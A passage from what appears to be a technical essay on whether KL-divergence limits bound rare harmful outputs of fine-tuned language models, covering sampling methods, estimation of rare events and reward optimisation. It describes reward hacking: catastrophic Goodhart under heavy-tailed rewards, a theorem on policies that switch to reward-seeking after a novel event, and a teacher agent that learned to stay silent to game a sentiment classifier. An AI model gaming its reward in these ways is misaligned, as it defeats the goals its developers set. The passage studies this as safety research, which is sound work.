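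Mroueh also derives limits for several other divergences. The next table lists their values for best-of-64 sampling, along with the ratio cap, and shows what each would guarantee if the developer knew nothing else.

| Divergence | Largest value for best-of-64 | Limit on a one-in-a-billion harm |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.92 | 92% |
| Reversed KL | 58.8 nats | practically none |
| KL | 3.17 nats | 17.6% |
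| Chi-squared | 31.3 | 0.018% |
| Rényi, order 5 | 3.76 nats | 1.3 in a million |
| Max-divergence | 4.16 nats | 64 in a billion |

Every row describes the same sampler. Its max-divergence is only about one nat larger than its KL divergence, but knowing the max-divergence gives a limit on the harmful event's probability that is millions of times lower. A developer who reports only the KL divergence leaves out most of the evidence that the sampler is safe.

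The KL formula is an upper limit, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares it with exact values for reference models that choose uniformly among a fixed number of responses. With ten equally likely responses, for example, best-of-64 almost always returns the top one, so the exact divergence is 2.29 nats.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer ranks the reference model's possible responses by score and samples from the top fraction f, keeping their original proportions. Every response in that fraction becomes 1/f times as likely and every other response becomes impossible, so

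q ≤ p/f

With f = 1/64, the quantilizer has the same guarantee as best-of-64 sampling but scores higher on average, because it raises the probability of every response it keeps by the full factor of 64. Its responses lie on average at the 99.2nd percentile of the reference model's scores, compared with the 98.5th for best-of-64. No model with the same cap on its ratios can have a higher average score, since the quantilizer gives the best responses as much probability as the cap permits.

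Ranking every possible response is impossible in practice, but sampling achieves the same guarantee. The system can draw 6,400 responses and pick one at random from the 100 with the highest scores. The expected number of harmful responses among the 6,400 is 6,400p, so the chance of picking a harmful one is at most 6,400p/100 = 64p.

Both methods limit how much harm can increase, but they don't make a common harm rare. If the reference model complies with a borderline request 10 percent of the time and the reward model scores compliant responses higher, best-of-64 sampling returns a compliant response 99.9 percent of the time.

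### What a ratio limit costs

Best-of-64 sampling generates 64 responses for every one it returns. Training the model instead would avoid this, but a ratio limit is hard to enforce on a trained model because ratios multiply over the tokens of a response. If each token may become at most 1 percent more likely, a response of 1,000 tokens can become about 21,000 times as likely. Keeping the whole response within a factor of 64 would require a limit of 0.42 percent per token.

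Testing can't easily confirm a limit on max-divergence either, because max-divergence depends on the single largest probability ratio, which may belong to a response that never appears in a test. KL divergence is an average, which is much easier to estimate from samples, but a limit on it constrains rare harm less tightly.

A ratio limit can also prevent useful changes. Suppose the reference model uses a helpful format in one response out of 1,000, and the developer wants the adapted model to use it every time. The cap must then be at least 1,000, which allows the probability of a harm to rise from one in a billion to one in a million. This is still far better than a KL constraint alone, because the smallest KL budget that permits the change, 6.9 nats, would allow that probability to reach about 36 percent.

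Birrell and colleagues call a cap on the ratio untenable in many applications, because it excludes every distribution whose tail falls more slowly than the original's. In their model of lithium-ion battery failures, the cap would exclude some of the errors they want to test for.

Requiring even a finite Rényi divergence can be too strict. Doubling the variance of a normal distribution gives a new distribution whose KL divergence from the old is only 0.15 nats, but whose Rényi divergence of order 2 is already infinite by the formula that Atar and colleagues give.

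### Filters that act on the harm itself

These divergences treat harmful and harmless responses alike, so a limit strict enough to contain the harm also restricts harmless responses, whereas a filter can restrict only the harmful ones.

Suppose a system draws responses from the reference model and discards any that a classifier flags as harmful. The classifier flags 90 percent of harmful responses and 1 percent of harmless ones. The probability of a harmful response then falls from one in a billion to about one in 10 billion. The filtered model's KL divergence from the reference model is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats. A KL divergence of 0.01 nats is therefore compatible with both a tenfold reduction in harm and a 795,000-fold increase.

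*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter applied during generation. For each candidate next token, a classifier estimates the probability that the finished response will be safe. The system excludes tokens whose estimate is below a threshold c and samples from the rest in their original proportions. In the paper's experiments, this method achieved better trade-offs between safety, helpfulness and similarity to the original model than existing methods of steering a model during generation.

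Einbinder and colleagues prove that if the estimates are exact, the filtered model is at least as safe as the original on every prompt. In the notation used here, this means q ≤ p, which is stronger than any ratio cap above 1. They also bound how often the filter interferes with responses that would have been safe anyway. For a prompt with a one-in-a-billion chance of harm and a threshold of 0.9, the filter interferes with at most nine safe responses in a billion.

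Real classifiers make errors, and these are hard to rule out when harm is very rare, because a classifier trained on the reference model's own responses would have only about one harmful example per billion. Einbinder and colleagues calculate how far errors of a given size can move the filtered model from the ideal one, and find that only errors on tokens whose true safety is close to the threshold matter. But they measure this movement in total variation distance, so a bound of ε still allows the probability of a one-in-a-billion harm to rise by as much as ε.

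The filter's structure gives some protection even when the classifier is wrong. Excluding tokens raises the probability of each remaining one by a factor of 1/Z, where Z is the share of probability the filter keeps at that step. If the filter removes at most half of the probability at any step, and removes tokens at no more than six steps in any response, no response becomes more than 2⁶ = 64 times as likely. This guarantee is at least as good as that of best-of-64 sampling.

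If a KL budget was the only limit on a model's further training, adding a filter afterward lowers the worst-case probability of harm by less than the filter's catch rate. Suppose again that the classifier catches nine tenths of the reference model's harmful responses. The tenth it misses has an original probability of 10⁻¹⁰, which training within a budget of 0.01 nats can raise to 0.068 percent. The worst case without the filter is 0.0795 percent, so the filter lowers it by only about 15 percent. Under a cap on the ratios, the same filter lowers the worst case tenfold.

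## Which KL value and which original probability belong in the bound?

Every limit so far depends on two numbers, the KL budget δ and the original probability p. The running example uses 0.01 nats and one in a billion, but a developer has to measure or enforce both. The KL value must cover a whole response, apply to the prompt in question, and compare the adapted model with the trusted model. Someone who uses the KL per token, or the KL measured from last month's version, can get a limit that is far too low. The original probability is hard to obtain because ordinary testing can't show that an output is as rare as one in a billion.

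### KL per token and KL per response

A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the text before it. The log ratio ln(P(x)/Q(x)) of a response is therefore the sum of its tokens' log ratios. Averaging this sum over the adapted model's responses gives the chain rule:

KL(P‖Q) = average, over responses from P, of Σₜ KLₜ

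KLₜ is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions for token t, given the text the adapted model has generated so far.

A small KL divergence per token can add up to a large one over a whole response. The following table assumes 0.001 nats per token and an original probability of 10⁻⁹ for a harmful response, whatever its length.

| Response length | KL of the response (nats) | Largest new probability of harm |
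|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.01 | 0.0795% |
| 100 tokens | 0.1 | 0.679% |
| 1,000 tokens | 1 | 5.91% |
| 10,000 tokens | 10 | 51.6% |

Beyond about 20,700 tokens, the total KL exceeds ln(1/p), and the limit no longer rules out any probability for the harmful event. To keep a 1,000-token response within 0.01 nats, the developer can allow only 0.00001 nats per token.

The bound depends on whether the 0.001 nats per token is an average or a cap at every token. If it is an average, the whole nat can fall on one token, such as the first, where the model either refuses or complies. The probability of harm can then reach the full 5.91 percent. If it is a cap and one token decides whether the response is harmful, that probability can reach only 0.00955 percent. But if the response can turn harmful at any of its 1,000 tokens, with an original probability of 10⁻¹² at each, the same cap allows 5.7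 percent, almost as much as the average does.

Per-token divergences must be added up along text sampled from the adapted model. Suppose the reference model opens with a certain phrase once in a million responses, and one in a thousand of those responses is harmful. The adapted model opens with the phrase in 1 percent of its responses, and those responses are always harmful. The phrase contributes 0.082 nats and the continuation contributes 0.01 × 6.9 = 0.069 nats, for a total of 0.151. A developer who adds up the same divergences along text from the reference model gets only 0.082 nats, because that text almost never contains the phrase.

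*Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study of how reinforcement learning changes a model's token choices, does measure differences along the trained model's own outputs, but it uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence at each token. That divergence never exceeds ln 2, and a sum of its values can't replace δ in the formula.

Cohen and colleagues apply the chain rule to the whole lifetime of a long-running agent. Their KL limit takes the maximum over everything the agent might observe, so it holds whatever the outside world does. If the divergence per step is fixed, the total grows for as long as the agent runs.

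### KL averaged over prompts

For models that respond to prompts, researchers usually report the average KL divergence over a collection of prompts, as Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) note in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*. As with Fano's inequality, this average bounds only the average probability of harm. We can show this by treating each prompt and its response as a single outcome. Both models receive the same mix of prompts, so the KL divergence between their distributions over these pairs is the average of the per-prompt divergences, and grouping the pairs into harmful and harmless can't raise it. This follows from a general property called joint convexity, which *Fano's inequality for random variables* derives from the data-processing inequality in much the same way.

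An adapted model whose KL divergence from the reference model averages 0.01 nats across prompts can behave exactly like the reference model on almost every prompt and be certain to do harm on the rest. If the original probability of harm on a prompt is one in a billion, making harm certain there requires 20.7 nats, so a model can do this on about one prompt in 2,070 without exceeding the average. A test on 1,000 randomly chosen prompts would include none of these prompts 62 percent of the time.

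This model's average probability of harm is 0.048 percent, which is lower than the 0.0795 percent that a model with a KL divergence of 0.01 nats on every prompt can reach. But anyone who uses one of the affected prompts gets a harmful response every time, and someone who finds such a prompt can reuse it.

A limit on the average KL still gives some protection on most prompts. If the average is 0.01 nats, at most 1 percent of prompts can have a divergence of 1 nat or more, since KL is never negative. On the rest, the probability of harm stays below 5.91 percent if it was originally one in a billion. A developer who wants the limit of 0.0795 percent for every user has to keep the divergence within 0.01 nats on every prompt.

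The KL divergence, the original probability and the new probability must also be averaged over the same mix of prompts, though the theorem in *Fano's inequality for random variables* allows any mix. An average KL over everyday requests therefore doesn't bound harm on requests from people who are trying to misuse the model. In experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, the effect of a KL penalty did carry over from the customer's data to unrelated conversations, but no KL bound guarantees that training will generalise this way.

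### Repeated updates

A company may update its model every few weeks and check each version against the one before. But KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, as Cohen and colleagues show in a short proof, so the divergence between the first and latest versions can exceed the sum of the divergences between successive versions.

In one example, a trusted policy never takes some action, while a base policy takes it with probability ε/2, where ε is at most 1. The proposed policy is identical to the base policy, so its KL divergence from the base is zero. The trusted policy's KL divergence from the base is −ln(1 − ε/2), which is less than ε. But the proposed policy's KL divergence from the trusted policy is infinite, because the proposed policy sometimes takes the action, which the trusted policy never does.

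The reference model that Cohen and colleagues consider is a base model trained to imitate trusted people. A small KL divergence of the model from the people would limit the model's harm, but such training typically achieves only a small divergence of the people from the model. With that divergence bounded by ε = 0.01, the model can take a harmful action 0.5 percent of the time even if the people never take it. The p in the bound must therefore be the action's probability under the reference model, however careful the people it imitates are.

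Suppose a developer updates a model repeatedly. Each version may be up to 0.01 nats from the previous one, and each update raises the probability of harm as far as that limit allows. The last column of the next table shows how high the probability could go if the developer instead measured KL from the original model and allowed a total of 0.01 nats times the number of updates.

| Update | Harm, measuring from the previous version | Actual KL from the original (nats) | Harm, measuring from the original |
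|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08% | 0.01 | 0.08% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 0.11 | 0.15% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 0.36 | 0.22% |
| 4 | 4.6% | 0.78 | 0.29% |

After four updates, the model's KL divergence from the original is 0.78 nats, although the divergences of the individual steps sum to only 0.04 nats. By the thirteenth update, more than half of its responses can be harmful.

In the first update, each harmful response contributes a log ratio of 13.6 nats. The second update starts from a version where harm is no longer rare. Raising it from 0.08 to 0.74 percent multiplies its probability by only 9.3, a log ratio of 2.2 nats, so the same KL budget covers far more harmful responses.

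The remedy is to keep a copy of the trusted model and measure every new version against it. A trust region like Schulman and colleagues' doesn't do this, because it limits each training step relative to the policy just before it. Limits on the largest ratio P/Q are safer when updates are repeated, because the ratios multiply. Four updates that each make any response at most 1 percent more likely make it at most 4.1 percent more likely in total.

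### Why samples can miss most of the KL

Developers cannot sum the KL divergence over all possible responses, so they estimate it. The simplest method draws responses from the adapted model and averages ln(P(x)/Q(x)). This estimate is correct on average, but Amini and colleagues warn that it varies a lot from sample to sample and can even be negative.

Both problems appear with the worst-case model at 0.01 nats, which produces harm in 0.0795 percent of its responses. A sample of 1,000 responses has about a 45 percent chance of containing no harmful ones. The KL estimate is then −0.0008 nats, because every harmless response is slightly less likely under the adapted model than under the original. The estimate rises to 0.0128 nats with one harmful response and 0.0264 with two. A developer would need about 147,000 responses to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the true KL.

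Many software libraries for learning from human feedback use a different estimator, which John Schulman proposed in 2020. It adds Q(x)/P(x) − 1 to each log ratio. This added term has mean zero when the two models can produce the same responses, and it makes every sum non-negative. For a sample with no harmful response, the estimate is about 0.0000003 nats, which has the right sign but is still far below 0.01. Amini and colleagues also show that this estimator's variance can be unbounded.

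Their own estimator uses the chain rule. It samples a response from the adapted model and, at each position, computes the exact KL divergence over the whole vocabulary instead of using only the sampled token. They prove that its variance is never higher than the simple method's. In an experiment that trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, the estimator gave the most stable estimates of those they compared.

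For rare harm, the improvement depends on where the two models diverge. If the first token decides whether a response is harmful, a single sample gives the full 0.01 nats, because the calculation includes tokens that the model didn't pick. Suppose instead that both models use a certain opening in one response out of 1,000. After it, the adapted model responds harmfully 76 percent of the time and the reference model one time in a million. The total divergence is again about 0.01 nats, but all of it comes after the opening. If we sample 1,000 responses, there is a 37 percent chance that none has the opening, and the estimate is then zero.

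The missing part can be much larger than 0.01 nats. Kwa and colleagues found a string with an original probability of about e^−1340. If an adapted model produced that string in one response out of 1,000, its KL divergence would be 1.3 nats, but a sample of 1,000 responses would miss the string 37 percent of the time. A low estimate is therefore weak evidence of a low KL divergence unless the developer can also rule out very large log ratios. A system that enforces a KL limit at every token during generation avoids this problem because it doesn't have to estimate the divergence from a sample.

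### What a clean test shows about p

The original probability p has to come from tests of the reference model. Suppose n responses contain no harmful one. If the true probability is p, a result this good has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5 percent and solving for p gives the one-sided upper limit at 95 percent confidence:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is ln 20, or 2.996, rounded up. *Manifold Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on estimating the dimension of data, applies the exact formula to 60 runs without an error and gets an upper limit of 4.87 percent, compared with 5 percent from the approximation.

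Supporting a claim of one in a billion this way takes about three billion responses with no harmful ones among them. The test also needs a classifier that almost never raises a false alarm, because flagging even one harmless response in a million would produce about 3,000 alarms that someone has to check.

The formula is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses it to bound the probability that a model gives a harmful response to a fixed prompt. A two-sided interval at the same confidence gives a limit of about 3.7/n for a clean test.

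They add a search that gives a lower bound on p without statistical uncertainty. All possible responses form a tree that branches at every token. The search expands the branches that look most likely to lead to harm, judging by the model's internal activations. Whenever it finds a harmful text, it adds the text's exact probability to a running total. Harmful texts it hasn't found could only increase the total, so the total is always a valid lower bound, even if the search looks in the wrong places.

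In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, for the ingredients of an explosive, and counted a response as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names. At the standard sampling temperature, the search, limited to 1,000 tokens, found a lower bound of 4 in 10 million on the probability of a harmful response. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit from the same number of tokens was 5.2 percent.

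A developer who wants to bound the worst case needs the upper limit on p. With a KL budget of 0.01 nats, p = 5.2 percent allows harm in up to 8.6 percent of responses. The lower limit is useful for rejecting a model. Since p is at least 4 in 10 million, the maximum harm rate the budget allows is at least 0.14 percent. The tree search would have to confirm that all but a billionth of the probability leads to harmless responses to give an upper limit of one in a billion, which is hopeless for long texts.

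### Estimating rare outputs without billions of samples

Several methods from 2026 need far fewer samples than plain testing, but most give a best estimate of p rather than a guaranteed upper limit.

Importance sampling draws responses from U, a version of the model that produces harm more often, and weights each harmful response x by Q(x)/U(x) to correct for the difference. A harmful response that U produces a thousand times as often as Q therefore counts as a thousandth of a response. Harmless responses count as zero, and the average over all responses from U equals p.

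In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues build the unsafe version by activation steering. They take a vector that points from typical safe responses towards unsafe ones and add it to the model's internal activations. To limit the ratios Q/U, they can also blend in the original model or switch back to it after the first few tokens. They choose these settings using a tenth of the test requests.

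In tests on five chat models with 313 harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 responses of the unsafe version generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary responses. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate a probability of around one in ten thousand from 500 samples.

When Microsoft's Phi-4 gave only its most likely response, it answered 1 percent of the requests harmfully. Given up to 10,000 attempts at each request, it answered 27 percent of them harmfully at least once.

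Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request about demeaning someone because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹² in the original wording and 0.15 percent in the most harmful rewording. The value of p for one prompt is therefore a poor predictor of its value for a close paraphrase. However, estimates on 30 percent of the reworded requests predicted fairly well how bad the worst of the rest would be.

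Ten thousand ordinary samples are far too few to confirm an estimate as low as 5 × 10⁻¹². Importance sampling is correct on average, but if the unsafe version rarely produces some form of harm that the original model does produce, most runs will miss that harm and give too low an estimate.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) address this in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* by changing the model's weights instead of adding a vector. Their training signal rises as the output gets closer to the event, so training needs no examples of the event, which would be hard to find. They penalize divergence from the original model more strongly when a few samples start to dominate the estimate.

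They tested the method on more than 300 events with probabilities down to 10⁻⁹, for which they had independent reference values. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ that depended on certain tokens appearing, it was over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the error stayed within a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) in 95 percent of repeated runs. The two models tested had only about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the events were simpler than "usable weapon instructions".

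In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) extrapolate from models in which the harm is common. They create a series of models between Qwen 3 4B and a version whose tendency to refuse has been removed by blending the two models' token scores. They measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, fit a straight line to the logarithm of that rate where the rate is below 50 percent, and extend the line to the original model.

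Pernice and Aranguri took requests that the original model refused 100 times in a row and predicted which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method matched plain sampling that used up to 30 times as many responses, and it did better than importance sampling. This tests whether the estimates put requests in the right order, which is easier than getting each probability right. Pernice and Aranguri caution that the straight line is only an observed pattern and may fail elsewhere.

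Methods from statistical physics work with text from the original model. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026, presented at ICML), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues repeatedly cut off the end of a response and let the model write a new one. They accept or reject the new version with a probability that favours high scores on the property of interest, and later correct for this bias.

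Dorman and colleagues studied a model of about 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, and asked how often its text becomes very hard to read. In slides for their talk, they report estimates as low as 10⁻¹⁴ from about a million samples. Their error analysis suggests that the most extreme estimates have the right order of magnitude but could still change substantially with longer runs. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with known probabilities below about 10⁻⁵, it never found them. The method needs a score that rises gradually towards the event, which a readability measure can provide but a yes-or-no judgement of harm can't.

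A related approach divides one very rare event into a series of less rare stages, so that a sampler can estimate the probability of each stage separately. If each of nine stages has a one in ten chance of following from the previous one, the final event has probability 10⁻⁹. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses score levels as the stages and also proposes a scoring rule for comparing estimates of very small probabilities. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, instead shift sampling towards unfinished responses that look more likely to end in the rare event, without training a second model.

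The probability of harm can also be estimated over a whole range of prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) generates prompts from an explicit distribution and searches for increasingly severe behaviour. The study tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate the probability of responses that use excessive computing resources. The estimates apply to the study's distribution of prompts, so a developer should combine them only with a KL average over the same distribution.

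### How much an error in p matters

Under a KL limit of 0.01 nats, doubling p from one in a billion raises the largest possible q by only 5 percent, and multiplying p by ten raises it by 20 percent. Under a proportional bound, such as q ≤ 64p for best-of-64 sampling, doubling p doubles the bound.

The next table shows what a developer can guarantee after a clean test of the reference model, using the 95 percent upper confidence limit on p.

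| Clean responses | Upper limit on p | Worst case at 0.01 nats | Worst case for best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.7% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 1.4% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.52% | 1.9% |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 0.18% | 0.019% |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 0.086% | 190 in a billion |

After a short test, the KL limit gives a tighter bound than best-of-64 sampling's proportional bound, which becomes the stronger guarantee only with much more evidence. The proportional bound's advantage for rare harm therefore depends on knowing that the harm is rare. Under the KL limit, going from a million clean responses to a billion only halves the worst case.

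Yang and colleagues' estimates are more than accurate enough for a KL bound. If the best estimate of the original probability is one in a billion and the true value may be up to 16 times higher or lower, the worst-case probability at 0.01 nats is between 0.066 and 0.1 percent, while the best-of-64 limit is between 4 and 1,000 in a billion.

Even rewording affects the worst case much less than it affects the estimated probability. The two estimates for Phi-4, 5 × 10⁻¹² and 0.15 percent, differ by a factor of 300 million, but the worst cases at a KL of 0.01 nats are 0.057 and 0.97 percent, which differ by a factor of 17. The best-of-64 limits, 0.3 in a billion and 9.6 percent, still differ by a factor of about 300 million.

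An error in the KL value matters far more than an error in p. If the true divergence is 0.1 nats instead of 0.01, the worst-case probability of a one-in-a-billion event is 8.5 times as high. A developer who relies on a KL limit should therefore put more effort into getting the KL value right than into estimating p.

An estimate of exactly zero is the exception, because setting p = 0 in the formula would imply that harm is impossible under any finite KL budget. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Angell and colleagues' method gave 0.0 for the same request about gender, while one rewording had an estimated probability of 14 percent. A developer who finds no harmful response should replace zero with the upper limit on p calculated from the number of samples.

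## Does training push a model towards the worst case?

Training pushes a model towards the worst case when harmful responses earn far more reward than harmless ones. A KL budget of 0.01 nats allows a one-in-a-billion output to reach 0.0795 percent of responses. Many other models also fit within that budget, and the reward determines which of them training favours.

### The exact optimum

Training with a KL penalty looks for the model P that has the highest value of

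average reward − β · KL(P‖Q)

where the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution, which Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, write as

P*(x) = Q(x) · e^(r(x)/β) / Z

Here r(x) is the reward of response x, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimum multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward.

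Suppose the highest and lowest possible rewards differ by R. The factor for a harmful response is then at most e^(R/β) times the factor for a harmless one, so the odds of harm rise at most e^(R/β)-fold. It follows that

q ≤ e^(R/β) · p

This bound is multiplicative. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, no output becomes more than about 22,000 times as likely, so the probability of a one-in-a-billion output stays below about 22 in a million. The bound reaches 1, and becomes vacuous, when R/β equals ln(1/p). For a one-in-a-billion output, that happens at β = R/20.7, or about 0.048 if R is 1, and the bound is also vacuous for any weaker penalty.

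The bound holds for the exact optimum, but not for every model at the same KL divergence. Suppose the reward is 1 for responses in a certain format, which the reference model uses 0.041 percent of the time, and 0 for all others. With β = 0.1, the optimum uses the format in 90 percent of its responses, at a KL divergence of 6.7 nats. Even if the harmful output also earns the full reward, its probability rises only to 2.2 in a million, but some other model at 6.7 nats produces it in 35 percent of responses.

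If a developer caps the KL divergence instead of penalising it, the optimum has the same form, and the cap determines β. If the reward is 1 for harmful responses and 0 for all others, the optimum is the worst-case model. With a cap of 0.01 nats, β is 0.074 and this model produces harm 0.0795 percent of the time.

With real rewards, a model can usually raise its score more easily than by producing the rare harmful output. Suppose a helpful style that the reference model uses half the time also earns a reward of 1. The optimal policy then uses almost all of the 0.01 nats to make the helpful style more likely, because that raises the average reward far more. Every rewarded response, harmful or helpful, becomes only 1.14 times as likely. For the harmful output to become a thousand times as likely, its reward would have to be about 25 times that of the helpful style.

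### Models that are nearly optimal

Training stops short of the optimum, P*. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the penalised score of any model P is below the maximum by exactly β · KL(P‖P*). If a model's score is ε below the maximum, its KL divergence from P* is therefore ε/β nats, and the usual KL calculations apply with P* in place of the reference model.

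With β = 0.1 and a shortfall of 0.001 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, the trained model is 0.01 nats from the optimum. If the optimum leaves the probability of the harmful output at one in a billion, the trained model can still produce it up to 0.0795 percent of the time. If the optimum has raised that probability to 22 in a million, the trained model can produce it up to 0.26 percent of the time.

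A developer would struggle to detect such a shortfall. If half of all responses earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the developer needs 250,000 scored responses to reduce the standard error of the average to 0.001. The reward doesn't push the model towards this particular error, but a good final score doesn't rule it out.

### Rewards with heavy tails

The ratio limit assumes that rewards have a limited range. Kwa and colleagues study rewards with an unlimited range, treating each reward as the sum of a response's true quality and an error. They ask whether a KL limit keeps training from exploiting the error. The answer depends on whether the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value increases.

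If it is, some models have a KL divergence close to zero and an arbitrarily high average reward. Such a model can be built by raising the total probability of all responses with reward above a threshold t to α = c/t, for a constant c, while keeping their relative proportions. This is the two-ratio model again, with "reward above t" as the event. Each of these responses earns more than t, so together they add at least about c to the average reward. The KL divergence is about α · ln(α/q₀), where q₀ is the event's original probability. As t grows, α shrinks faster than the logarithm grows, so the divergence goes to zero.

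Suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A reward above 1,000 then has a probability of one in a billion. Raising that probability to one in a thousand adds about 1.5 to the average reward and produces a KL divergence of 0.0128 nats, the same as in the running example. For a threshold of one million, raising the probability to one in a million gives the same gain with a divergence of 0.000027 nats. If the new probability shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/t as t increases, for example as t^(−0.8), the gain grows without limit while the divergence still approaches zero. In that example, increasing the threshold from 1,000 to one million raises the gain from 6 to 24 and reduces the divergence from 0.057 to 0.0005 nats.

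Almost all of this model's responses are the same as before, so their true quality hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. When the reward is heavy-tailed, Z is infinite and the penalised problem has no best solution, so the closed-form optimum does not rule this out.

If the reward has light tails, the gain in average reward must shrink to zero with the KL divergence. Mroueh shows that when the tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, the gain grows at most like the square root of the divergence. For normally distributed rewards, 0.01 nats can raise the average by at most 0.14 standard deviations. This limits how much reward a model can gain by making rare, high-reward responses more likely, but it doesn't limit the probability of any one harmful output.

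Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 2-chat. The rewards looked approximately normal, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. Overall, the results were consistent with light tails.

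Random samples reveal little about the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring strings. If a model gave the best of these strings in 1 percent of its responses, the KL divergence would be the 13.35 nats mentioned earlier, and the average reward would rise by less than 0.03 points. A model could gain far more at the same divergence by sampling only from the best 1.6 in a million of Llama's ordinary responses.

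That string scored roughly two points above the average response. Training would make it common only if β were below about 0.0014, because the extra reward has to exceed β times 1,340 nats. A class of harmful responses with the same score and an original probability of one in a billion would become common if β were below about 0.09. The test therefore gives much less reassurance about harm in ordinary language than about gibberish.

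Kwa and colleagues point out that their low-KL models are only one family of high-scoring models, and that training may well produce a model outside it. Clipping the reward to a fixed range prevents the problem, but it can distort what the system learns. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards gets the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### What an imitator does in new situations

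Cohen and colleagues start from a different weakness, the reference model's own uncertainty. In their theory, the reference model is an ideal Bayesian imitator that learns from a record of trusted people's actions. It gives every computer program that could describe their behaviour a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. It then predicts the next action by averaging over the programs that fit the record so far.

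Their Theorem 1 concerns the first time that some event E occurs, such as a situation that the people never faced. For any reward function, there is a policy that earns close to the maximum reward from then on and has only a modest KL divergence from the imitator. The proof works as follows:

1. Take any program that describes the people's behaviour. Modify it so that it behaves in the same way until E occurs and then switches to a search for high reward.
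2. The modified program needs Δ extra bits, which describe the reward function, the event, a target value and the search procedure. Its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original.
3. Before E occurs, both programs make the same predictions, so the record cannot favour one over the other.
4. When E occurs, at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's prediction therefore comes from reward-seeking programs. A policy that follows them has a KL divergence of at most Δ · ln 2 nats from the imitator.

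If 30 extra bits were enough, the imitator would give the reward-seeking policy a probability of at least about one in a billion, and a KL budget of 20.8 nats would let an adapted model follow it with certainty. This calculation doesn't depend on how the people themselves behave. It also doesn't depend on how long the policy runs, because the switch uses up KL budget only once.

More training data barely helps. E must be an event that has not yet happened, and a longer record leaves fewer simple ones. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

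Their remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible models gives it, and uses the remaining probability to ask a human for help. With high probability, a KL limit relative to this cautious imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the people it imitates. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and the ideal Bayesian imitator is impossible to compute. The theorem is therefore a warning about very careful predictors and doesn't give a number for any existing language model.

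### The teacher that learned to say nothing

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference model. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a sentiment classifier rated the reply. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

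They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. So they built a network that cannot exceed a given KL budget over the whole conversation, and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and the classifier gives an empty reply a neutral 0.5. The agents used most of their KL budget on the first few empty turns. After that, Mixtral itself assigned a high probability to further silence, so each additional empty turn added very little KL. With 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies, and more reward, into the same 256 tokens. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for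 that switch, and the agent was silent less reliably.

Cohen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo to compare the teaching in pairs of transcripts. It rated the untrained Mixtral above the 10-nat agent in 85 percent of pairs and above the 20-nat agent in 89 percent. It rated the 10-nat agent above the 20-nat agent in 82 percent.

A KL budget of 10 nats can make an event certain if its original probability is at least one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, Mixtral assigned this behavior too high a probability, and training exploited the error.

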